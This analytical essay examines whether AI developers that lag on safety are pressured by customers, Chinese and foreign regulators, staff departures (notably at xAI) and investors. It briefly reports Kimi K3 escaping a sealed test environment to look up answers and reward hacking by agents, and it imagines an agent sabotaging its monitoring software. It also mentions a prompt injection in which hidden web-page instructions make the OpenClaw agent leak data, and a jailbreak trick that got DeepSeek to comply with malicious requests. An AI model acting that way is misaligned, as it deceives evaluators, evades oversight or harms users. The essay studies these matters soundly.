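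The new framework may partly imitate other companies' documents. It has "scaling" in its name, like Anthropic's policy, and in it the company promises a "model spec", OpenAI's term for a public description of how its models should behave. This fits the copying step of the race to the top, though companies that face the same laws and technical problems would probably write similar documents anyway.

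The first big open release under the framework shows one of its weaknesses. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release, and it put detailed results on the model's download page, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report. A late report matters less for a closed model, because the company can still act on what outsiders find in it. When the weights are open, outsiders see the full evidence only after the release can no longer be undone.

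### What outsiders can do with open weights

Meta argues that publishing weights is also "part of how safety work advances across the field". Its framework adds that the wider community can independently inspect open models and assess what they can do. This is a good argument, because a university laboratory can look at the calculations inside an open model, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and run thousands of tests without the developer's permission. It can also repeat a test on the same model a year later. SecureBio couldn't do that with Grok 4.7, whose refusals changed within a month.

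Publishing weights weakens the penalty for a bad model, but it also makes the model's faults easier to find, which can help outsiders notice a careless developer. DeepSeek discloses little about its safety practices, but anyone can check whether its open models refuse to help with a cyberattack. Outsiders can learn much less from the weights about how the company protects its unreleased models or treats employees who raise concerns.

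In *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg makes the broader case that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety" and warns against limiting the most advanced AI to a few institutions. Whether wide access makes people safer depends on what defenders can do with it. Programmers can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw in their software and fix it before the attacker exploits it. Defence against a new pathogen is much slower, because even if an AI model designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to make and distribute it.

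The research argument doesn't require a developer to publish its newest model at once, because researchers can learn a lot from one that is several months old. The delay also gives the developer time to see how people misuse the closed version. Meta's current approach has this advantage, whatever its commercial reasons. But when researchers find a dangerous fault in an open model, the developer can fix only the next version, and the people who most want to exploit the fault are the least likely to upgrade.

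## Chinese developers and the pressures they face

Chinese laboratories earn their money in quite different ways, and several of them depend on foreigners. This weakens the argument about separate markets, which would be strongest if the laboratories formed one group, with customers at home who ignored foreign complaints about safety.

### Customers and owners

MiniMax, which makes the companion chatbot Talkie, earned more than 70% of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Z.ai, which listed in the same month, by contrast earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from models it installed on customers' own systems, mostly in China. It has found more foreign users since then, including Coinbase.

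Moonshot grew quickly in 2026, and much of the interest came from abroad. Its annualised revenue reached $300 million in June, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing power. By September it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue if they hosted Kimi, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Any of the three could drop Kimi if the model embarrassed it.

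Alibaba and DeepSeek are less exposed to foreign pressure. Alibaba makes most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing in China, so losing a few foreign Qwen customers would barely affect its revenue. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work.

The companies' owners overlap more than their customers do. Alibaba and Tencent both hold shares in Moonshot, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile invested in it in May 2026.

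| Developer | Main income | Owners and backers | Known safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing, mostly in China | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Separate safety teams for the Qwen models and for the company |
| DeepSeek | Discloses little | Grew out of High-Flyer | Work on stopping AI agents from cheating at tasks |
| MiniMax | Mostly foreign customers | Listed in Hong Kong | Not graded in the *AI Safety Index* |
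| Moonshot | Subscriptions and paid access, with strong foreign demand | Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and others | Filtered hacking material from one model; not graded in the index |
| Z.ai | Mostly Chinese organisations in 2025, more foreign ones since | Listed in Hong Kong | Some safety research built into its products |

Premise 1, that laggards have their own separate customers, is therefore false for MiniMax and doubtful for Moonshot, but more plausible for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Having foreign customers doesn't necessarily put a developer under more pressure over safety, though. For example, an American teenager who chats to a character on Talkie puts no more pressure on MiniMax than a Chinese teenager would.

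### What Chinese users worry about

Chinese people seem much more comfortable with AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll cited in Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. However, online panels in China tend to overrepresent educated people in cities. Ipsos also didn't ask respondents whether they would switch to a safer chatbot.

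Chinese users pay attention to AI risks that affect them directly. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak its owner's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the title refers to the agent's lobster mascot). The phrase passed a million views on RedNote, a popular social network, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

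A million views is not many in a country of China's size, and some readers were probably more interested in the lobsters than in safety. The episode also concerned product safety, since a leak would harm the person who had installed the agent, so it doesn't suggest that Chinese users would reward a developer for protecting people who don't use its product.

### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all five developers in the table, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models. Nine of those had a result published at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

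The companies may have run tests they didn't publish. The count also treats a small variant of an old model the same as a flagship release. Even so, nine is very low for an industry that publishes so many model weights.

Researchers in China are publishing more about safety. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase doesn't prove that companies have become more careful. But the October briefs of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* list some activity inside companies, including a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating at its task.

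Concordia AI also tests leading models itself. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Total risk can evidently rise despite more papers and better safeguards if the models' abilities grow faster.

### Chinese law and the content it controls

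Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company usually has to assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the main regulation, which dates from 2023, commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", a pairing that Xi Jinping has used since 2014.

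Companies prepare for the filing with a 2024 technical standard that lists 31 risks, including discrimination, leaks of personal information, and content that violates "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a second bank of questions it should answer.

This test is demanding, but it mostly covers content. It would catch a chatbot that discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, but the regulator would learn little from it about whether a model could deceive its operators or help someone design a pathogen. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to confuse political control with protection against disasters. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks between the two countries about catastrophic risks, but calls key parts of the state's approach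 "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

A company that has built filters for political questions can add filters for questions about nerve agents with fairly little extra work. But filters on a Chinese chatbot don't affect a copy of the model that somebody runs in Brazil, and the 2023 regulation doesn't apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China.

Some rules are closer to ordinary product safety. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a binding rule on companion chatbots. Chinese developers now have to follow it even if no parent complains, whereas Character.AI restricted teenagers' conversations after lawsuits and bad publicity.

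Chinese authorities have also begun to discuss catastrophic risks, though mostly in non-binding documents. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched an association as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). At the association's first big public session that summer, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make biological or chemical weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The internet regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks in September 2026.

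Officials don't seem to think loss of control is urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. China's standards body plans six priority standards for AI agents over the next year or two. Its report on them includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but focuses on more immediate problems such as data leaks.

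### Leaving safety to the state

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute told Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. It urged all three to do more research of their own.

A defender of the Chinese companies could argue that a law binds a company more firmly than a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models become too dangerous, but a Chinese company can't drop the filing requirement when a competitor gets ahead. The Chinese government can also force companies to make expensive changes. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company after regulators changed their rules, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. No customer or safety reviewer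 seems to have made a laggard do anything that expensive.

The reply is convincing for companion chatbots, because there is a rule to follow. It is much weaker for loss of control, because most of the guidance the company would defer to hasn't been written yet. The developer also knows its unreleased models better than any regulator does. If an agent starts to sabotage its monitoring software during training, the engineers need a plan that evening and can't wait for a standard due in 2028.

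The Chinese state also has its own reasons to want the companies to keep advancing. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models help China cope with American restrictions on computing power, build up its chip industry and spread its technical standards to poorer countries. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Given both statements, a company that took its lead entirely from Beijing would probably not slow down.

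Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises, so deference to the law doesn't fully explain their record. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers in these commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, but two years later it still hadn't published one. According to the newsletter ChinAI, Chinese companies can choose whether to register for safety assessments by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry.

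### Controls on what leaves China

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The commerce ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

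This could close part of the gap in the domestic rules, since it covers models that foreigners run. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A dangerous model could therefore still serve foreign customers from a data center in China. The 2-trillion-parameter threshold also depends on a model's size rather than how carefully it was developed. A carefully tested model with 3 trillion parameters would exceed the threshold, while an untested one with 500 billion would fall under the controls only because of its capabilities.

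Few observers expected the draft to end open releases. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as Beijing's way of showing that it can shut off the supply, and Concordia AI also expected open-weight releases to continue. But a developer whose foreign business depends on official permission has a strong reason to avoid embarrassing officials.

### What foreign governments did

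Foreign governments have penalised DeepSeek more than any other Chinese developer. Italy's data-protection authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices soon afterwards, mainly because they feared for the security of users' data.

DeepSeek did change its practices in South Korea. The country's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 and found that DeepSeek had been passing users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without their consent. DeepSeek ended those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The suspension worked quickly because the regulator had asked for specific changes and could keep the app out of the stores until DeepSeek made them. The case also concerned product safety.

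In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it. The department has an interest in promoting American AI, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and check the DeepSeek result.

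The finding doesn't seem to have hurt DeepSeek much. A year later, it still had the second-largest share of US companies' spending on open models, behind Moonshot, and its safety grade had fallen.

Moonshot faced a similar evaluation before it had published Kimi K3's weights. The British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models. Forkast (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the American models averaged 76.2%.

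The assessment also found that K3's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment, and went ahead with the release. It could cite K3's low scores as a reason not to worry, but it lost that excuse with its next model, which was much better at hacking.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and said it had filtered cyberattack material out of the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as nearly equal to the best closed models. On a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

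*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data it used at an intermediate stage of training, and to a set of security exercises in the reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. It removed both and kept the general coding work.

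It then ran an unpublished test on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model got the source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. The scores for K3 and DeepSeek's model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

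| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Successes, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference from the four percentages, which are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce, although a larger test could produce them too. If there were only 21 tasks, the filter lowered the model's count by two, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rise from seven tasks to 17 would still be too large to attribute to chance.

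The filter removed only about a sixth of what the extra training had added. The released model is far better at hacking than the K3 that worried British and American officials in July. Anyone who has the weights can test the filtered model, but outsiders can't check the 90.5% figure without the unfiltered version. Maier still thinks the comparison is useful because developers rarely publish one, and suggests asking other developers to publish theirs.

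### Why Moonshot did it

Moonshot says it curbed its new Kimi model's hacking ability because it doesn't want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft came out a week before the model. That is too little time to filter the data, retrain a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters and test the result, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks.

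Moonshot could have anticipated the controls, though. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials had been privately discussing limits on foreign access since June. It names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but Moonshot would presumably have heard about the talks too. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, mentioned the deliberate limit on cyberattacks in its summary of the launch, so the filter at least brought the company some favourable coverage at home.

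Fear of foreign restrictions fits the timing even better. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 escaped from a sealed test environment and looked up the answers online. American commentators were also discussing a ban on foreign open models, which Lawfare argued against. Moonshot planned to raise $3 billion from investors and wanted American cloud companies to host its models, so by October it had good reason to look responsible.

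Customers are a less likely cause, at least directly. No known customer asked for a model that was worse at hacking, and some may have wanted one that was better at it. Lawfare describes a company that used an open model on its own servers to respond to an attack, finishing in hours what would usually take days. A model is less useful to security teams like that one when its developer filters out hacking skills. Microsoft, Amazon and Google might have raised the subject during the hosting talks, but there is no public evidence that they did.

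Moonshot may also have copied other developers. OpenAI had removed some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data of the open models it published in August 2025. Moonshot's staff may also have believed the filter was right. If that was the main reason, it is a little odd that they released K3 on schedule in July with safeguards that didn't work. But K3 was much weaker at hacking, and they may have changed their minds after the assessment.

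Pressure from Chinese and foreign governments is probably the best explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. If this explanation is right, Moonshot's market did not shield the company completely, but the pressure that reached it was mostly political. The filter also removed very little that most customers pay for, since K3.1 Pro remained competitive at ordinary coding.

Other Chinese developers responded differently. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was slightly better at exploiting flaws than the filtered Kimi. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the model's weights were public by 22 October. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in December that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a side issue.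 Moonshot is the clearest example so far, but one filtered model is not enough to show a trend.

Moonshot's principle may also matter less over time. The company justified the release partly by noting that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As closed models get better at hacking, the same reasoning would let Moonshot release models with stronger hacking abilities too.

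## Whether laggards can still hire the people they need

Employees can put pressure on a developer in ways that outsiders can't. They know which tests the company skipped, and a few of them may be the only people who can finish a new model.

When an employee who cares about safety leaves a laggard, the company loses her skill, which gives it a reason to improve. But it also loses someone who would have objected to a careless release, so managers may find it easier to carry on as before.

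### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining. The two can work together, since managers listen more carefully to someone who could easily leave. But the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, often leave first. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost its most demanding customers to trucks but didn't improve, partly because the government covered its losses.

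Suppose four of a laggard's ten best engineers want to delay a release. If they threaten to resign together, the company will probably wait, because it can't finish the work without them. If they resign one at a time over a year, the company can replace each of them with someone who doesn't mind, and by the end nobody is asking for a delay. Resigning therefore weakens the pressure for reform when the company can easily replace the people who leave and might have listened to them. If managers would have ignored them anyway, their leaving does little harm to safety at the company, and they may do more good at a competitor.

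People who leave a company can also say why in public. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, criticised the company's priorities when he left in May 2024, and then moved to Anthropic. Not everyone can speak as freely, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. When nobody is allowed to explain a departure, outsiders learn very little from it about the company's safety.

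### Where researchers go

American developers constantly hire from one another, so premise 1 is mostly false for their staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as tightly connected and recruiting from the same small pool of researchers.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track the movement of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported by Fortune (2025), and cover people hired over the previous two years.

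| Developer | Safety grade, Summer 2026 | Hires per departure, 2025 | Recent hires who stayed, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 5.7 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | C | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | D+ | 3 | 64% |

Anthropic does best on both measures. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. Fast growth raises the number of hires per departure at any company, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Anthropic could also offer shares that were likely to become much more valuable when it went public.

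The people who left DeepMind don't seem to have been looking for a safer employer. Over the 12 months to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta. Current and former employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in other companies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic and Mistral gained the most as DeepMind's share of hires shrank. They have the best and worst safety scores in the index, respectively. Mistral's weak safety practices evidently haven't stopped it from recruiting, although some of its new staff may have joined because they wanted to live in Paris.

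The most careful developers also seem to attract some people for reasons other than safety. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about new staff who join Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

### Why people left xAI

xAI had 12 founders, including Musk. Six had gone by 11 February 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the last of Musk's co-founders left in late March. By then Musk had said he was rebuilding the company from the foundations.

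Musk's management explains a good deal of the turnover. He said he had parted with some people to make the company faster. Wayt's *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* describes him as an extremely demanding boss who often fires people or makes them miserable enough to quit. Many of these departures would probably have happened even if the company had an excellent safety record.

Safety concerns overlap with workload and pressure to catch up as possible reasons for leaving. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models. Another co-founder, Greg Yang, left for health reasons.

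Some xAI founders had money and other plans. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss have since started Epochal, whose software lets AI agents browse the web as it was in the past (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Zhang put in $100 million of his own money (Faisal, 2026, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*). A higher salary is unlikely to keep someone that rich in a job he no longer wants. His starting a company is weak evidence that he had any particular complaint about xAI, including about the scandal, even though he had overseen its image product.

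Safety mattered to some of xAI's staff. In The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a former employee said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". The same reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, includes a claim that many people had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. A second former employee said Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model.

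Both accounts were anonymous, and neither establishes why a particular founder left. The public farewells mostly gave other reasons, and one engineer complained that all the laboratories were building the same thing and it was boring. Three people who worked on safety and model behaviour resigned in the weeks before the image scandal, but Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* notes that none gave a reason. Igor Babuschkin, the founder with the clearest public interest in safety, said when he left in August 2025 that his new investment firm would support safety research, but that doesn't show that he left because xAI was unsafe.

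### An engineer who objected

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders, says he repeatedly complained that the company wasn't giving safety enough priority. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

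Kim's account of Musk differs from The Verge's. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can dislike limits on sexual images and still want to know whether a model would help build a weapon. The difference matters because employees had little chance of changing the company from inside if Musk was the obstacle, but might have succeeded by reaching him if the obstacle was Ba.

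These are only Kim's allegations, but if they are true, Ba's departure removed an obstacle to safety work, even though he was the founder in charge of it. xAI's biology safeguards improved over the following summer, and his exit is only one of several possible reasons. Still, the number of people who leave a company doesn't show how many defenders of safety it has lost.

The day after Ba announced his exit, Musk divided xAI into four groups, for the chatbot, coding, image and video generation, and software agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None was a safety group, though people inside them could have worked on safety. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in its summer index. But xAI may have had a team that outsiders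 couldn't see, since it hadn't answered the institute's survey and somebody must have built the new safeguards it released with Grok 4.7 in September.

### What the departures cost

Losing skilled staff hurt xAI for a while. xAI reportedly paused its project to automate office work when Toby Pohlen left, weeks after taking charge of it. Musk apologised to applicants xAI had turned down and started reviewing their applications again, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

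More researchers followed the founders out. The Information counted over 50 Grok researchers and engineers who resigned or were laid off or fired after SpaceX bought xAI in February. Meta and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive, hired some of them.

But xAI recovered fairly quickly. QOSHE's *Inside the xAI exodus* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports that xAI hired two employees from Cursor, the coding company, and that by April Musk's group had a $60 billion option to buy the whole firm. Buying a company is an expensive way to recruit, but it brings in a team that already works together. xAI released three new versions of its main model between July and September. In November it laid off about 60 people who had worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, so it wasn't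 short of that kind of worker.

The engineers who remained had a strong financial reason to stay. When SpaceX went public in June, more than 4,400 current and former employees became millionaires on paper, and the remaining Grok engineers with shares could expect to sell them. 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article about some of those engineers, presents the listing as their reward for staying. SpaceX's money played much the same role as the Nigerian government's money did for the railway.

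### How many refusals would hurt

Top researchers may be so scarce that putting off even a few of them would hurt a laggard, but this depends on who else is hiring.

Suppose 100 researchers can do a particular job. Seventy don't mind working for a careless developer, and the other 30 would each want an extra $1 million a year to do it. A laggard that needs 40 people can hire from the 70 and pay nothing extra. But if its competitors have already hired 50 of those 70, it also needs 20 of the reluctant ones. If it has to pay everyone in the job the same, it pays an extra $40 million a year.

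If the competitors instead hire the 30 who care and 20 who don't, the laggard still has 50 indifferent researchers to choose from and pays no premium. Sorting therefore protects laggards in the labour market much as it does with customers. Amodei worries about recruits who join a leader for the money, but they might help put pressure on laggards, since each one leaves a laggard with one fewer researcher to hire cheaply.

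Even a $40 million premium is small for these companies. It would be 0.4% of a $10 billion budget. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that high salaries make sense for a developer that plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers.

The reply is more convincing for the few people who can lead a large project. xAI paused such a project when one founder left, and it would have had the same problem if he had turned down the job over safety. Unlike the 100 researchers in the example, people who have already trained a leading model are not interchangeable, and a laggard that loses one may be unable to hire another, whatever it pays.

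Meta reportedly offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. Several prized recruits soon left anyway, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. But Meta still hired enough people to launch Muse Spark in April 2026.

It is hard to know how much of that pay made up for a bad reputation on safety. Meta also had weaker models than its competitors when the hiring campaign began, and ambitious researchers may have wanted more money to join for that reason. Leading companies pay heavily too. OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, and Fortune (2026) lists Google and Anthropic among the companies offering large cash packages. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers and said his staff were staying. They may have accepted less money to work somewhere more careful, or thought Anthropic's shares were worth more.

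Rejected offers would be better evidence, especially when the same person had offers from both a leader and a laggard. Few rejections become public, because someone who ignores a recruiter's email has no reason to announce it.

### Recruiting in China

Chinese laboratories face less risk of losing researchers to American companies that lead on safety. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had only ever studied and worked in China. These researchers can move between Chinese companies, but none of the three Chinese companies in the *AI Safety Index* scores above a D-. An engineer who wants a clearly more careful employer may have to emigrate, which requires a visa and often a family willing to move.

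Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for Chinese developers' staff than for their customers. When employees can't easily leave, reform depends more on their speaking up, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Employees may still raise concerns informally with their managers, but outsiders would rarely hear about those conversations.

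Some Chinese engineers do go abroad, though not always to a leader. 字母榜 lists several people with Chinese names among those who stayed to work on Grok, and the founders of Epochal spent nearly three years at xAI.

### When agents do the research

Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose their bargaining power as AI systems do more of the work of building new models. A company whose agents could run most of its experiments would lose less when a researcher resigned. It would also have fewer employees who might notice a skipped test. An agent could object in their place, but only if the developer had trained it to, and a laggard might not do that.

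For now, AI tools may be giving experienced staff more power over their employers. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that 12 large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, while engineering hiring as a whole was down only 11%. It argues that one senior engineer with AI tools can now do work that used to take several specialists. If the same is true at AI laboratories, a laggard depends on fewer people, and each of them can do more damage by leaving. A junior engineer's threat to quit would matter less. However, only two of the 12 companies, Meta and Google's parent, own a developer in the index, and hiring also fell for reasons unrelated to AI.

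Senior researchers keep this power only while AI agents need experts to direct them. Once agents can choose research questions and judge the results, a laggard with enough computing power could manage without the people who refuse to work there. It might rent the agents from a leader, if the leader's terms allowed it. In that case, a researcher who turned down the laggard over safety could end up building the agents that do its research.

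## Whether investors charge laggards more for capital

A laggard can often make up for a poor reputation among researchers by paying them more, as long as somebody supplies the money. Investors could make that harder by demanding better terms from laggards than from their rivals. An advanced model costs a great deal to build before it earns anything, so a developer that pays more for capital can afford fewer chips and engineers. Ethical investors have spent decades trying to put this kind of pressure on polluters, and economists have studied how well it works.

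### What happens when some investors refuse

Suppose a careless company will be worth $1,000 million next year on average, but its exact value is uncertain. A hundred equally rich investors own equal parts of it. Because of the risk, they value it at only $950 million today (ignoring interest). If 20 of them refuse to own a careless company, the other 80 must each hold 25% more of it. In the simplest models of investing, the compensation they want for the risk also grows by 25%, from $50 million to $62.5 million, so the company's value falls to $937.5 million. Anyone who buys new shares then expects a return of 6.7% instead of 5.3%.

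If reform would bring the 20 investors back, it is worth $12.5 million to the company's owners, so they will pay for reform only if it costs less than that.

| Investors who refuse | Extra shares each remaining investor holds | Fall in the company's value | Would it pay for a $12 million reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | $1.0 million | No |
| 10% | 11% | $5.6 million | No |
| 20% | 25% | $12.5 million | Yes |
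| 50% | 100% | $50.0 million | Yes |

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) analyses this mechanism in a market where green investors refuse to own polluters and other investors don't mind. With realistic numbers, green investors must control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter reforms. At the time, they controlled 10% at most. Below the threshold, green investors lower polluters' share prices, but no polluter changes its behaviour.

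### Why the penalty is usually tiny

The example leaves out other companies. Suppose a careful company's shares rise and fall almost in step with the careless one's. The 80 remaining investors can then sell some of their shares in the careful company to the 20 who refuse to hold the careless one, and buy more of the careless company's shares at little extra risk. In the example, this multiplies the penalty by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two companies' returns. If ρ is 0.95, the $12.5 million penalty shrinks to about $1.2 million.

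Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how much socially conscious investors raise the cost of capital for the US companies whose shares they avoid. These investors hold less than 2% of the stock market's wealth and avoid about a quarter of its companies, whose shares move very closely with the rest. The estimated increase is 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $880,000 a year for a company that raises $20 billion. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that some investors will hold more of the avoided shares "for almost no inducement".

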